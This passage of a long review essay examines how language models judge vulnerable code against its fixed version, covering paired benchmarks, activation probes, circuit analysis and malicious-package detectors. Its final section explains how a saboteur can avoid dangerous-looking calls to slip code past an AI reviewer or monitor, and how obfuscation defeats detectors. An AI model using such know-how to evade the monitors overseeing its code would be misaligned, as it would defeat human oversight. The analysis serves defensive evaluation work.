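| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.068 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.026 | 0.608 |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged 18% of the pairs correctly and flagged both versions in 53%. GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table but judged only 11% of the pairs correctly, because it flagged both versions in 82%. Flagging every function would have given it almost exactly the same F1. Over all 42 combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which both versions were flagged, and 0.16 with the share of pairs judged correctly. The second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An F1 score on such functions therefore mostly measures how often the model flags code.

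Pair-correct can also mislead, because it doesn't penalize a model for getting a pair exactly the wrong way round. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scores higher on it than Opus, by 20.7% to 17.7%. But Qwen3-8B also reversed 11.2% of pairs, against 1.9% for Opus, so Opus has the better net score. Opus gave the two versions different verdicts in only 19.6% of pairs, but when it did, it had them the right way round 90% of the time. The equivalent figure for Qwen3-8B is 65%, and chance would give 50%.

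Most of the open models did worse. For 37 of the 61, the net score was indistinguishable from zero, and about a quarter of them flagged both versions of more than 80% of pairs. Security training didn't help. Seven models tuned for security work had net scores between −0.03 and 0.04. The best open model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, roughly matched Grok 4.3.

How the researchers collected the answers explains little of this. When other language models judged what each full analysis had concluded, pair-correct differed by a median of 0.001 from the score based on the verdict line alone. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens improved pair-correct by 0.022 on 90 pairs, which could easily be chance. However, the researchers used only one prompt, and o3-mini's improvement with the BugLens procedure suggests that the choice of prompt may matter a great deal.

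### What the two versions share

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that verdicts are "determined by the text common to both" versions. They base this on how often a model repeats itself. Opus flagged 63% of all the functions in the pooled pairs. A null model with that flag rate would produce the middle column of this table:

| Outcome | Null model at 63% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 40% | 53% |
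| Both cleared | 14% | 27% |
| Different verdicts | 47% | 20% |

Opus gave both versions of a function the same verdict far more often than it would have if it had judged them independently. The same was true of 64 of the 68 models, to a statistically significant degree. Three of the other four flagged every function, so their verdicts had no variation to test. The versions differ only in the fix, so something in the code they share must push a model towards the same verdict on both.

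"Determined" is a little too strong, and it would be fairer to say that the shared text influences verdicts much more than the fix does. If the shared text settled every verdict, the net score would be zero, but all seven API models scored above zero on these pairs. For 37 of the open models, however, the test found no sign that the fix moved verdicts in the right direction.

The vulnerable and fixed versions share much more than the dangerous words. In the buffer example, both contain `strcpy`, the network read, the size of the buffer and the whole route from the read to the buffer. A reviewer that reacted to the name `strcpy` would flag both versions, but so would one that correctly traced the attacker's text into the buffer and then overlooked the length check. In a longer function, the versions also share the number of pointers and loops, the style of the project, and any other vulnerability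 that the fix left in place. These results show that models respond weakly to fixes, but not whether dangerous-looking words are the reason.

A reviewer can also judge both versions of a pair correctly without following the data, because the fix adds words of its own, such as `if` and `sizeof`. For example, a reviewer that cleared any code containing a length check would judge the buffer pair correctly.

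### Changing which branch runs

One way to reduce this problem is to put the safe and unsafe code in the same program and change only the condition that chooses between them. Li, Branco and colleagues (2025), in *SV-TrustEval-C*, generated thousands of test questions on this principle. Here is a simplified illustration:

```c
int mode = 1;
if (mode == 1) {
    if (strlen(s) < sizeof(buf))
        strcpy(buf, s);
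} else if (mode == 2) {
    strcpy(buf, s);
} else {
    printf("none\n");
}
```

As written, the program is safe. If `mode` is 2, an attacker can overflow the buffer. If it is 3, the program is safe but no longer works as intended. The three versions differ by one digit and contain the same function names, so a reviewer has to work out which branch runs.

In the benchmark's counterfactual questions, a model must put an altered program into one of these three categories. The programs come from 377 files in the Juliet Test Suite, a synthetic collection of small examples, and cover 82 types of weakness. The researchers removed comments and names that gave away the answer. Random guessing would score about 33%.

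| Model | No examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.6% | 52.3% |
| Nine smaller or older models | 31.8–36.9% | 32.8–38.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on pattern matching than on logical reasoning, and the nine weaker models did score close to chance. But the researchers limited every answer to 50 tokens, which left no room to work through the conditions step by step. They also tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Llama gained 17 points from a few worked examples, which suggests that its first score understated its ability. The test measures a model's immediate answer, and models that reason at length before answering might do much better.

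In a related set of questions, the model must choose the condition that removes a vulnerability and keeps the program working. Llama 3.1 405B got 2.7% of these right without examples and 29.1% with them. The 2.7% score is so far below guessing that Llama probably misread the task or consistently chose one kind of wrong answer, so I would not use it to measure how well Llama follows data.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reason

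A verdict can also change in the right direction for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the models' explanations as well. Ten models were given the vulnerable and fixed versions of code from 114 known vulnerabilities, along with the functions that call it, the functions it calls, and the relevant types and global variables. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a description of the true cause that human experts had checked. A manual check of 400 comparisons found errors in 9% of GPT-5's rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

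Every model reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the strongest tested. These percentages are of all pairs, including those in which the model never found the vulnerability, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that a model that has found a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time.

Correct verdicts often came with a wrong explanation. This happened in 34.6% of cases with a plain prompt, 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness, and 30.3% overall. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function in which a call to `strncpy` could read past the end of a string. But its explanation identified a later call to `sprintf` as the flaw and described the `strncpy` call as good practice. Like GPT-4's mistake with `strncat`, this example was hand-picked, so it suggests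 that a function's reputation can mislead a model but doesn't show how often this happens.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models' explanations stay correct when code is reworded. They rewrote 100 Juliet programs, for example by renaming variables and inserting dead code, without changing the lines that caused each vulnerability. With the plain prompt, the ten models' average F1 for correct reasoning fell from 53% to 27%. When the prompt included the weakness type, it fell by 14.5 points. They also removed comments and function names that revealed the answer, so losing those hints may explain part of the drop.

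### Does missing context explain the low scores?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that a model may flag both versions out of caution about code it can't see, which would be consistent with the data-flow view. In their example from real software, a function stored a message length in a 16-bit variable, which overflowed on messages longer than 64 kilobytes. The fix widened the variable. Given only the fixed function, GPT-4o still flagged it because a helper called `erealloc` might fail to allocate memory and return a null pointer. In fact, `erealloc` stops the whole program when allocation fails. GPT-4o's warning was reasonable, but it needed the helper's code to rule out the problem.

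To test how much context matters, the researchers built CORRECT, a framework with 2,000 pairs from 364 projects. They supplied the functions that the code calls, down to two levels, along with type definitions and global variables. This context averaged about 13,000 tokens per pair, compared with about 1,600 for the function itself. They tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs.

Without the context, and with ordinary scoring, most models were 50–55% accurate, which is close to guessing. Under the full procedure, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and judged both members correctly in 37% of pairs. A reviewer that flagged all code with the same probability p would be expected to get at most 25% of pairs right, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 25%. In a paired test, the net score is twice the accuracy minus one, so DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.34. Grok 4.3 scored well below that on isolated functions,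 at 0.217, but the two studies used different pairs and different scoring.

Context was not the only help the models received:

- The prompt described the true type of weakness.
- Comments reading "//potential" marked the lines relevant to it, and the prompt told the model to concentrate on those lines.
- A model that flagged the fixed version for an unrelated reason was not marked wrong immediately. The researchers told it to ignore that problem and asked again, up to four times.

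The scoring was stricter in another respect, because a flag on the vulnerable version counted only if the explanation identified the known flaw. GPT-4o made these judgements and agreed with a human check in 91 of 99 cases. The rules treat the two versions fairly evenly, because both are scored on whether the model reported the known flaw. So DeepSeek-R1 could tell many vulnerable functions from their fixes when it was told where to look and what to look for. This agrees with the results for coding agents, but it is weaker evidence about a reviewer that has to find the suspicious lines itself.

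CORRECT also doesn't fully answer the objection that inspired it, because it supplies the functions that the code calls but not the functions that call it. Callers often determine whether an attacker controls an argument. The researchers only partly addressed this by marking arguments unrelated to the vulnerability. Lu and colleagues supplied callers up to three levels away and still found correct reasoning about both versions in under 30% of pairs. Missing callers therefore can't fully explain the failures, at least for the models they tested.

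CORRECT also examines the explanations for the remaining false alarms on fixed functions where DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed. DeepSeek-V3's explanations failed to mention the fix in 6 of 16 false alarms. One cited a missing check for zero before a division, although the fix had added that check. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, overlooked the fix in only 2 of 21 false alarms. Its other 19 explanations acknowledged the fix but wrongly called it insufficient. If those explanations reflect how DeepSeek-R1 reached its verdicts, its main problem was faulty reasoning about the fix rather than an automatic reaction to the surrounding words.

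### Wrong labels and familiar code

Wang and Huang examined 97 Phoenix flags on fixed code and found that 17 were not errors. If the same proportion applied to the pairs in which Opus flagged both versions, about 9 of its 53 percentage points would not be errors either. This estimate is rough because Phoenix and Opus may well flag different functions.

Wrong labels can't fully explain the low scores. Half of the 1,000 pooled pairs come from vulnerabilities that someone had reproduced by running the program. Even if every label in the other half were wrong and all 177 of Opus's correct pairs came from the reproduced half, Opus would have judged only 35% of those 500 pairs correctly. But a reproduced vulnerability may still be impossible to recognise from one function, and Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs. We therefore don't know how far Opus's 18% is below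 the best attainable score, although a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could often rank the two versions in a pair correctly.

The effect of familiarity with the code is harder to assess. Most of the benchmarks were public before any of the API models appeared, so both the functions and their fixes may have been in the models' training data. Memorised answers would normally raise scores, which makes low scores stronger evidence against the models. But memorisation could also lower scores if a model has memorised a function as the site of a well-known vulnerability and flags every version of it, including the fixed one. None of these experiments tested for this effect.

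### Why TREAT reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad evaluation of models on programming tasks, reports that GPT-4.1 judged 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs correctly, which looks incompatible with the findings above. Other studies that asked a single model about each version separately found less than 25%.

The reason is almost certainly that TREAT shows the model both versions together and asks for a pair of labels. A model can then find the few lines that differ and decide which version looks safer. It can also guess that one version fixes the other and label them differently. Choosing at random which one to call vulnerable would then score 50%, not 25%. GPT-4.1 gave the versions different labels in 97.8% of pairs. When it judged single functions from PrimeVul in the same study, its accuracy was 59.8%.

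DeepSeek-R1 took part in both kinds of test, and each used 200 pairs from PrimeVul:

| Study | How DeepSeek-R1 saw the versions | Pair-correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | separately | 17% |
| Gao and colleagues | together | 81.7% |

The samples and prompts were different, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of 65 points.

The high scores still don't prove that the models followed the data flow. Fixes usually add code, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pooled pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, many of which came from PrimeVul. A reviewer that always called the shorter version vulnerable would do about as well as GPT-4.1 on such pairs without understanding the code. The order of the two versions could also reveal the answer. Gao and colleagues do not mention shuffling it in their description of the test, and if the vulnerable version always came first, answering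 "vulnerable, benign" every time would score 100%.

GPT-3.5's results suggest that something of this kind affected the answers. It labelled 47.9% of pairs exactly the wrong way round and only 13.0% correctly, whereas random guesses would have split evenly between the two. GPT-3.5 may have preferred to call the longer version vulnerable, or the version in a particular position if the order was fixed. Stronger models may have had the opposite preference, and if so, that preference would explain part of their success.

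Seeing both versions didn't help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both as vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B cleared both in 79.3%. But if seeing both versions accounts for even part of GPT-4.1's score, a model can often notice a fix that would not have changed its verdict had it seen each version separately. That matters for pull-request reviewers, which normally see the old and new code side by side. Their task is still harder than TREAT's, because both versions may be safe or both may be vulnerable, and the reviewer can't assume that one of them is the fixed one.

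## What the models' internal activations show

A model that gives a function and its fixed version the same verdict may have failed to detect the difference, or it may have detected it and not used it. Either would produce the low pair scores, so researchers have started looking at *activations*, the numbers a model computes between input and answer.

### How a linear probe works

A language model splits code into tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or a bracket) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token; in Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096. Averaging the lists over all the tokens gives a single list, h, for the whole function.

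A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until vulnerable functions tend to score higher than safe ones. The language model doesn't change. A weighted sum can't do much analysis, so if a probe succeeds, the model must already have done most of it. Weissberg and colleagues used much the same technique to recover code metrics from small detectors.

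The probe's score for a vulnerable function minus its score for the fixed version is w·(h_vulnerable − h_fixed). The constant cancels, and so does most of what the two versions have in common. The probe ranks the pair correctly if this difference is positive, which would happen half the time by chance. Ranking is easier than giving verdicts, because a verdict needs a threshold that works for every function.

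### Probing vulnerable functions and their fixes

Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on the same 1,000 pooled pairs that they had used to test verdicts. They kept each project's functions together, so a probe never scored a project it had trained on. For six models they compared the probe with the written verdict and with the probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the function was vulnerable. This table shows how often each method ranked the vulnerable version higher, counting ties as half right:

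| Model | Written verdict | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.6% | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 49.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 47.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.1% | 44.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 44.8% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.7% | 51.4% | 80.8% |

The probabilities did no better than the yes-or-no verdicts, even though they can reflect small differences in risk. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled pairs, though, and could have learned from them that the vulnerable version is usually shorter. Always calling the shorter version vulnerable is right for 87.5% of these pairs, which is more accurate than any of the probes.

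The researchers therefore looked at the 564 pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78% of these correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

This control is weaker than it sounds. The vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs. Even if all 125 were among the 564, the fixed version would be longer in the other 439, and picking the shorter version as the vulnerable one would be right at least 78% of the time. The paper reports a score of 50% for length on these pairs, which contradicts its own counts unless it measured length in two different ways. A probe would probably struggle to detect such small differences in length from averaged activations, but it could easily learn to recognise the kind of code that fixes add.

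The 125 pairs in which the fix removed code suggest that it did. On these pairs, the median probe was right only 55% of the time, and predictions from word frequencies were right 45% of the time. A probe that measured only length would have got all of them wrong, so the probes used something else too. But a probe that recognised vulnerability in general should have done much better.

The remaining signal works when a fix adds code, and word frequencies capture only part of it. The signal need not come from tracing data flow. A language model has learned from its training text that a check for `NULL` resembles a check for zero, while a word counter has to learn each word separately from a thousand pairs. This difference alone might explain the 14-point gap. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not train a probe on length-matched pairs alone, or on a network with random weights, which would have helped to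 show where the signal comes from.

### Ranking pairs and judging single functions

Melo, Catarino and colleagues found a similar signal in eight code models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters (*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, 2026). They averaged each model's activations on vulnerable C functions and on the fixed versions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In 87–88% of held-out pairs, the activations for the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than those for the fixed one.

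The same activations were much less useful for judging a function alone. A probe scored a randomly chosen vulnerable function higher than a randomly chosen safe one only about 65% of the time. Functions differ from one another far more than a function differs from its own fix, so the small shift visible within a pair is hard to detect across unrelated functions. Probes were much better at distinguishing types of weakness, such as buffer overflows and injection, with a median of 88% on the same measure. These models' activations are therefore a better guide to the kind of code than to whether it is safe.

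The direction was about as effective at layer 3 as at layer 23 of a 28-layer model. By layer 3, a model has done little to connect distant parts of a function, which suggests that the signal comes largely from local wording or syntax. Melo and colleagues adjusted for length, but their adjusted figures are for single functions. They also warn that the direction may partly reflect code changes in general. To test this, they would need pairs from ordinary refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, but they found too few in C.

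Probes have also worked on types of weakness they were not trained on, though with a smaller effect. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on four types of weakness in Python and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. In five models, the probes ranked the two versions of the code correctly in 61–67% of pairs. Ranking by the model's probability of answering "yes" was correct for 45–58% of pairs with the best prompt for each model, and the probe's advantage over this method was statistically significant for only one model. The models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72–97% of cases. In preliminary runs on weaknesses found mainly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance.

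### Do models look for signs of safety?

Circuit analysis tries to identify the parts of a model that produce its answer, whereas a probe shows what can be extracted from the model's activations. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) applied circuit analysis to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, using 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul.

They concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers scored each head on the functions that the model had classified correctly:

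I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

Here m is the average of the largest weight, and H is the entropy, which is higher when the weights are spread more evenly. A negative score means the head's attention was more sharply focused in safe code. The five heads with the strongest scores all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49. The top head's attention peaked on particular tokens in safe functions and stayed diffuse in vulnerable ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors" and conclude that the model flags code when it finds no familiar signs of safety, such as a bounds check.

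Length could produce the same pattern, because attention tends to spread out over a longer function. The paper reports roughly 25,000 to 220,000 active units in vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 in safe ones. Counts that large are presumably totals over all the tokens, so the vulnerable functions may have been much longer. The paper describes no control for length.

The attention patterns are only observations, but the researchers also intervened by switching components off. They did this on functions that the intact model had judged correctly:

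| Switched off | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The head in the last row ranked fifth among the supposed safety detectors, and the table has no result for the top one. If the absence of a safety signal leads to a flag, switching this head off should make the model flag more code, but it flagged less. The percentages match a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, so the model stopped flagging 32 vulnerable functions and started flagging only 11 safe ones. If those 305 functions were all the ones it originally got right, the intact model had also wrongly judged 153 of the 236 vulnerable functions safe, which is unlikely for a model that flags code by default.

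These interventions show that the components affect the verdict, but not that they detect safety. The paper doesn't compare them with random heads or neurons, and switching off layer 11 made the model misjudge a third of the safe functions too, so some of the effect may be general damage. In another experiment, the researchers added the average activation of safe functions to vulnerable ones. At layer 14 this changed over 45% of the verdicts, but the average could reflect any difference between the two groups, including length.

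A safety detector is still plausible, and it would fit the explanation in BugLens that o3-mini cleared code because it contained a check, even an ineffective one. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the direct intervention on a safety detector is evidence against the idea.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Suppose a model's last layer had only two numbers: `danger`, which rises with how risky the function looks, and `check`, which is 1 if the function tests the length of its input. If the model flags code whenever `danger` exceeds 0.5, `check` has no effect on the verdict. A probe trained on functions and their fixed versions would still find `check` and could rank every pair correctly, even while the model flagged both versions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information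 from earlier processing that later layers never access.

Something similar happens when models write code. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) ranked attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how well a probe could distinguish safe from vulnerable code using each head's output. They then switched off the top 256 heads one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. A head's probe rank was almost completely unrelated to the size of this change. For each of five types of weakness, the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th in the probe ranking.

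The choice of heads mattered when the researchers tried to make the model write safer code. For cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, 54.9% of the model's answers were vulnerable before any adjustment. Adjusting the heads that the probe ranked highest lowered this to 52.9%, while adjusting those with the largest measured effect lowered it to 17.6%. A good probe score is therefore a poor guide to what drives a model's behaviour, although reviewing code may use different heads from writing it.

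Models also encode information that is closer to data flow than a general signal of risk is. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes to recognise a variable's role, such as adding up a total or keeping the largest value so far. A variable's role depends on how the program updates it, and renaming the variable hardly affected the probes. When an edit removed the role, the probes scored the original program higher than the edited one in 81–88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text. But at a fixed threshold, the probes still assigned the variable its old role in 68–71% of the edited programs.

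Vasson and colleagues then altered activations linked to these roles while models were writing code. Some variables changed roles, but often because the program had stopped working. Role changes in programs that still passed their tests were not clearly more common than with random alterations. These models encode some information about what a variable does, independently of its name, but the experiment didn't establish that they use it when they write code.

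### An intervention that would test it

Neither Cichoń and Dmitruk nor Melo and colleagues tested whether changing the signal they found would change a verdict. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for whether statements are true. They removed small sets of features from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and counted how many of its true-or-false answers changed. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The model still gave a valid answer every time, so the changes weren't a sign that it had broken down.

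For code review, the cleanest version would transfer just the probe's signal from one member of a pair to the other. Let ŵ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A researcher would run the model on the fixed function, pause at the layer that the probe uses, and replace the activations with

h_new = h_fixed + [(h_vulnerable − h_fixed)·ŵ] ŵ

Adding the same amount to every token's activation would shift the average by that amount. The probe would give the fixed function the same score as the vulnerable version, and the parts of the activations perpendicular to ŵ would not change. The model would then finish its computation and give a verdict. The reverse transfer would start from the vulnerable function and give it the fixed version's score.

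If the verdicts changed to match the transferred signal more often than they did after random shifts of the same size, the model would be using the information. If they changed only when the signal was made much stronger, later layers could respond to it, but it would normally be too weak to affect the verdict. No change at all would suggest that the model doesn't use this direction, though it might hold the same information elsewhere. The way the probe was fitted could also explain the lack of change. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to pick out directions that the network doesn't use.

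Even a positive result would not show what the direction represents. Most of the training pairs contain a fix that adds code, so the direction might represent whether a function has a check rather than whether that check stops the attacker's data. A researcher could test this by adding a check that protects nothing and measuring whether the activations move as far along the direction as they do after a real fix.

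## What reliance on wording means for catching disguised sabotage

The bugs in most of these experiments were honest mistakes. *Disguised sabotage* is deliberately harmful code written to look like ordinary code or an honest mistake. Reliance on wording is a more serious weakness against sabotage, because the saboteur can choose words that look harmless.

### Code that looks odd and code that looks ordinary

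*Obfuscated* code also hides what it does, but its author has rewritten it to be hard to follow, often with long meaningless names and blocks of encoded text. A reviewer can see at a glance that something is hidden. Disguised sabotage gives no such sign. In the earlier Rust example, the `<=` that lets the program read past the end of an array looks the same whether the author wrote it by mistake or on purpose.

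A reviewer that goes by appearance may therefore catch obfuscated malware and miss disguised sabotage. It will also raise false alarms, since some companies obfuscate harmless code to protect their intellectual property. A reviewer that follows data flow has roughly the opposite strengths. Obfuscation makes the flow hard to trace, but disguised code is often perfectly readable. The `<=` comparison lets a bad index through whatever its author intended, so a reviewer that checks it doesn't need to guess at motives. (Nor can it tell sabotage from a mistake, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the author again.)

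*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2026) found that models tend to overlook small but meaningful bugs in code that resembles familiar patterns, so looking ordinary seems to help a bug get through review.

### How a recall of 84% can become 40%

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful changes that contain a dangerous-looking call and 40% of those that don't. A test set has 1,000 harmful changes, and 80% of them contain such a call.

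| Harmful changes | Number | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dangerous-looking call | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Without one | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |

If a reviewer catches 95% of sabotaged changes that contain dangerous-looking calls and 40% of those that don't, its recall on a set where 80% contain such calls is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84. Against an author who always avoids such calls, the same reviewer's recall is 0.40, so it misses 60% of the sabotaged changes instead of 16%.

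If q is the share of harmful changes that contain a dangerous-looking call, then

recall = 0.40 + 0.55q

Programmers' habits determine q for accidental bugs. Programmers who make honest mistakes don't avoid `strcpy` to fool a reviewer, so past bugs give a fair estimate of q for future accidents. A saboteur can choose q, and will choose the value the reviewer handles worst. Average recall on accidental bugs therefore overstates the protection against sabotage, so a test suite should also report recall on the worst group. Collections of past bugs probably also overstate the protection because they contain only bugs that somebody found.

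A saboteur may also get more than one try. If the reviewer judges three changes independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 41% at the average recall (1 − 0.84³) and 94% at the lower one (1 − 0.40³). Disguised sabotage looks like a mistake, so an author who is caught can apologise, fix it and carry on contributing, whereas openly malicious code might get its author banned after the first catch.

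A package that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere, and both steps normally require recognisable operations, which limits how far its author can disguise it. The worst case applies mainly to authors who want to plant a vulnerability, since they can often do so without any suspicious call, as with the copying loop in the earlier buffer example. Nobody has isolated the effect of dangerous names on a current model's verdict, so the real gap could be much smaller than 55 points, or larger.

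The same reasoning applies when an AI system writes the code and the reviewer monitors that system. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

### Malicious packages after obfuscation

Most of the evidence on deliberately harmful code comes from package registries, where obfuscation is common. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, tested IntelGuard on Python packages before and after obfuscation. IntelGuard extracts the code around sensitive operations and looks up similar examples in a collection built from security companies' reports. It then gives a language model the code, the examples and experts' explanations of why those examples were malicious.

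For the obfuscated test, the researchers ran 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages through a tool that randomises names, encodes strings and rearranges the control flow. Obfuscating both groups was a good choice, because a reviewer couldn't score well just by flagging whatever looked odd. This table gives recall and false alarms, some of them worked out from other published figures:

| System | Ordinary: malicious caught | Ordinary: harmless flagged | Obfuscated: malicious caught | Obfuscated: harmless flagged |
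|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 98.5% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 4% |
| SocketAI | 87.1% | 6.5% | 87.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 96% | 2.1% | 15% | 9% |

GPT-4o-mini did well on ordinary packages but missed 85% of the obfuscated malicious ones. The larger GPT-4o wrongly flagged 62% of the obfuscated harmless packages. We would expect a reviewer that had worked out what the code did to avoid both errors, since obfuscation doesn't change what code does. But the obfuscation tool also made the data flow harder to trace, so we can't conclude from these results that the models relied on names in particular.

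The researchers credit the retrieved expert knowledge for IntelGuard's advantage of almost 44 points in accuracy over GPT-4o-mini. However, IntelGuard ran on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. SocketAI, a sequence of three prompts without retrieved knowledge, ran on GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, and reached 84.1% accuracy on the obfuscated packages, against IntelGuard's 96.5%. That comparison suggests a benefit nearer 12 points, though the gap also reflects other differences between the two systems. Under obfuscation, SocketAI's recall hardly changed but its false alarms roughly tripled, so it seems to have treated unusual-looking code as a sign that a package was malicious.

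IntelGuard also found 54 previously unreported malicious packages on PyPI in about three months, but it may be less useful against disguised sabotage. In 58% of the expert explanations the researchers analysed, the experts argued that the code did something contrary to the package's purpose, as when a charting library gave an outsider remote control of the machine. A vulnerability in a function that belongs in the package would not stand out in this way.

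### Files too large to read

Some malicious code escapes review because the model never receives it. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) describe a program that prepares JavaScript files for a language model. It decodes hidden code, separates bundled modules, removes code that doesn't affect sensitive operations, and shortens very long names and strings. They tested it on 512 npm files of more than 25,000 tokens, 166 of them malicious, using two detectors, a single prompt and a three-stage sequence of prompts, each with three models.

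| Detector | Model | Files scanned, before | Files scanned, after | Malicious files missed, before | Malicious files missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 100% | 36.7% | 21.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% | 100% | 34.9% | 19.3% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% | 100% | 34.3% | 15.7% |
| Three stages | GPT-5 nano | 69.1% | 98.8% | 30.1% | 16.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% | 99.4% | 28.3% | 20.5% |
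| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% | 100% | 40.4% | 22.3% |

The largest improvement is 18.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek with a single prompt. The researchers counted every unscanned malicious file as a miss, which is reasonable because a registry can't inspect all unscanned files by hand. But much of the improvement therefore comes from scanning more files rather than judging them better. When they compared verdicts on the same inputs before and after the preparation, the single-prompt detector had corrected 27 misses and made 18 new ones. The three-stage detector had corrected 16 and made 13 new ones.

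DeepSeek initially detected heavy obfuscation in one package but judged the code to be "likely a legitimate commercial library". After CASHEWS decoded the code and exposed its data flow, DeepSeek correctly reported that the package sent system information and licence credentials to a fixed outside address, and changed its verdict to "malicious".

In the other case, CASHEWS couldn't decode a hidden payload and shortened it instead. DeepSeek's maliciousness score rose from 0.3 to 0.9 even though the model had less of the payload to read, presumably because of how the remaining code looked. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues accept that obvious obfuscation can be enough for a correct verdict, but point out that an investigator who needs to know what the code does must still decode it.

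### Correct verdicts without the harmful behaviour

A larger comparison also found that models were better at calling a package malicious than at identifying what made it so. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models on both tasks. With the best settings for each model, the average F1 was 0.91 for the verdict, 0.75 for the general category of harmful behaviour and 0.52 for the specific behaviour, chosen from a list of 47. The 0.91 is uncertain because that test used only 103 files, 10 of them malicious.

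The averages for individual behaviours, over all settings, vary a great deal:

| Behaviour | Share of real cases found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Running text as code | 78% | 63% |
| Running a shell command | 71% | 86% |
| Downloading a harmful payload | 49% | 16% |
| Sending private data out | 35% | 82% |
| Choosing which module to load at run time | 3% | 21% |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models scan for keywords and don't trace data. The first two rows fit this explanation, since a single call such as `eval` often reveals these behaviours. The third row also fits, because the models often mistook ordinary downloads for attacks. The models usually didn't report packages that send private data out, which a model can recognise only by connecting the data with its destination.

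The last row fits less well, because loading a module at run time normally involves a recognisable call too, yet the models missed nearly all the cases. Some labels also overlap. The list has several kinds of data theft, and the models recognised the general category in 56% of cases, so in some of their apparent misses they probably chose a closely related label. In one package, the label referred to an attack that its author had commented out, while the model reported a command that would run. The researchers didn't change any keywords while holding the behaviour fixed, so their conclusion is stronger than their evidence.

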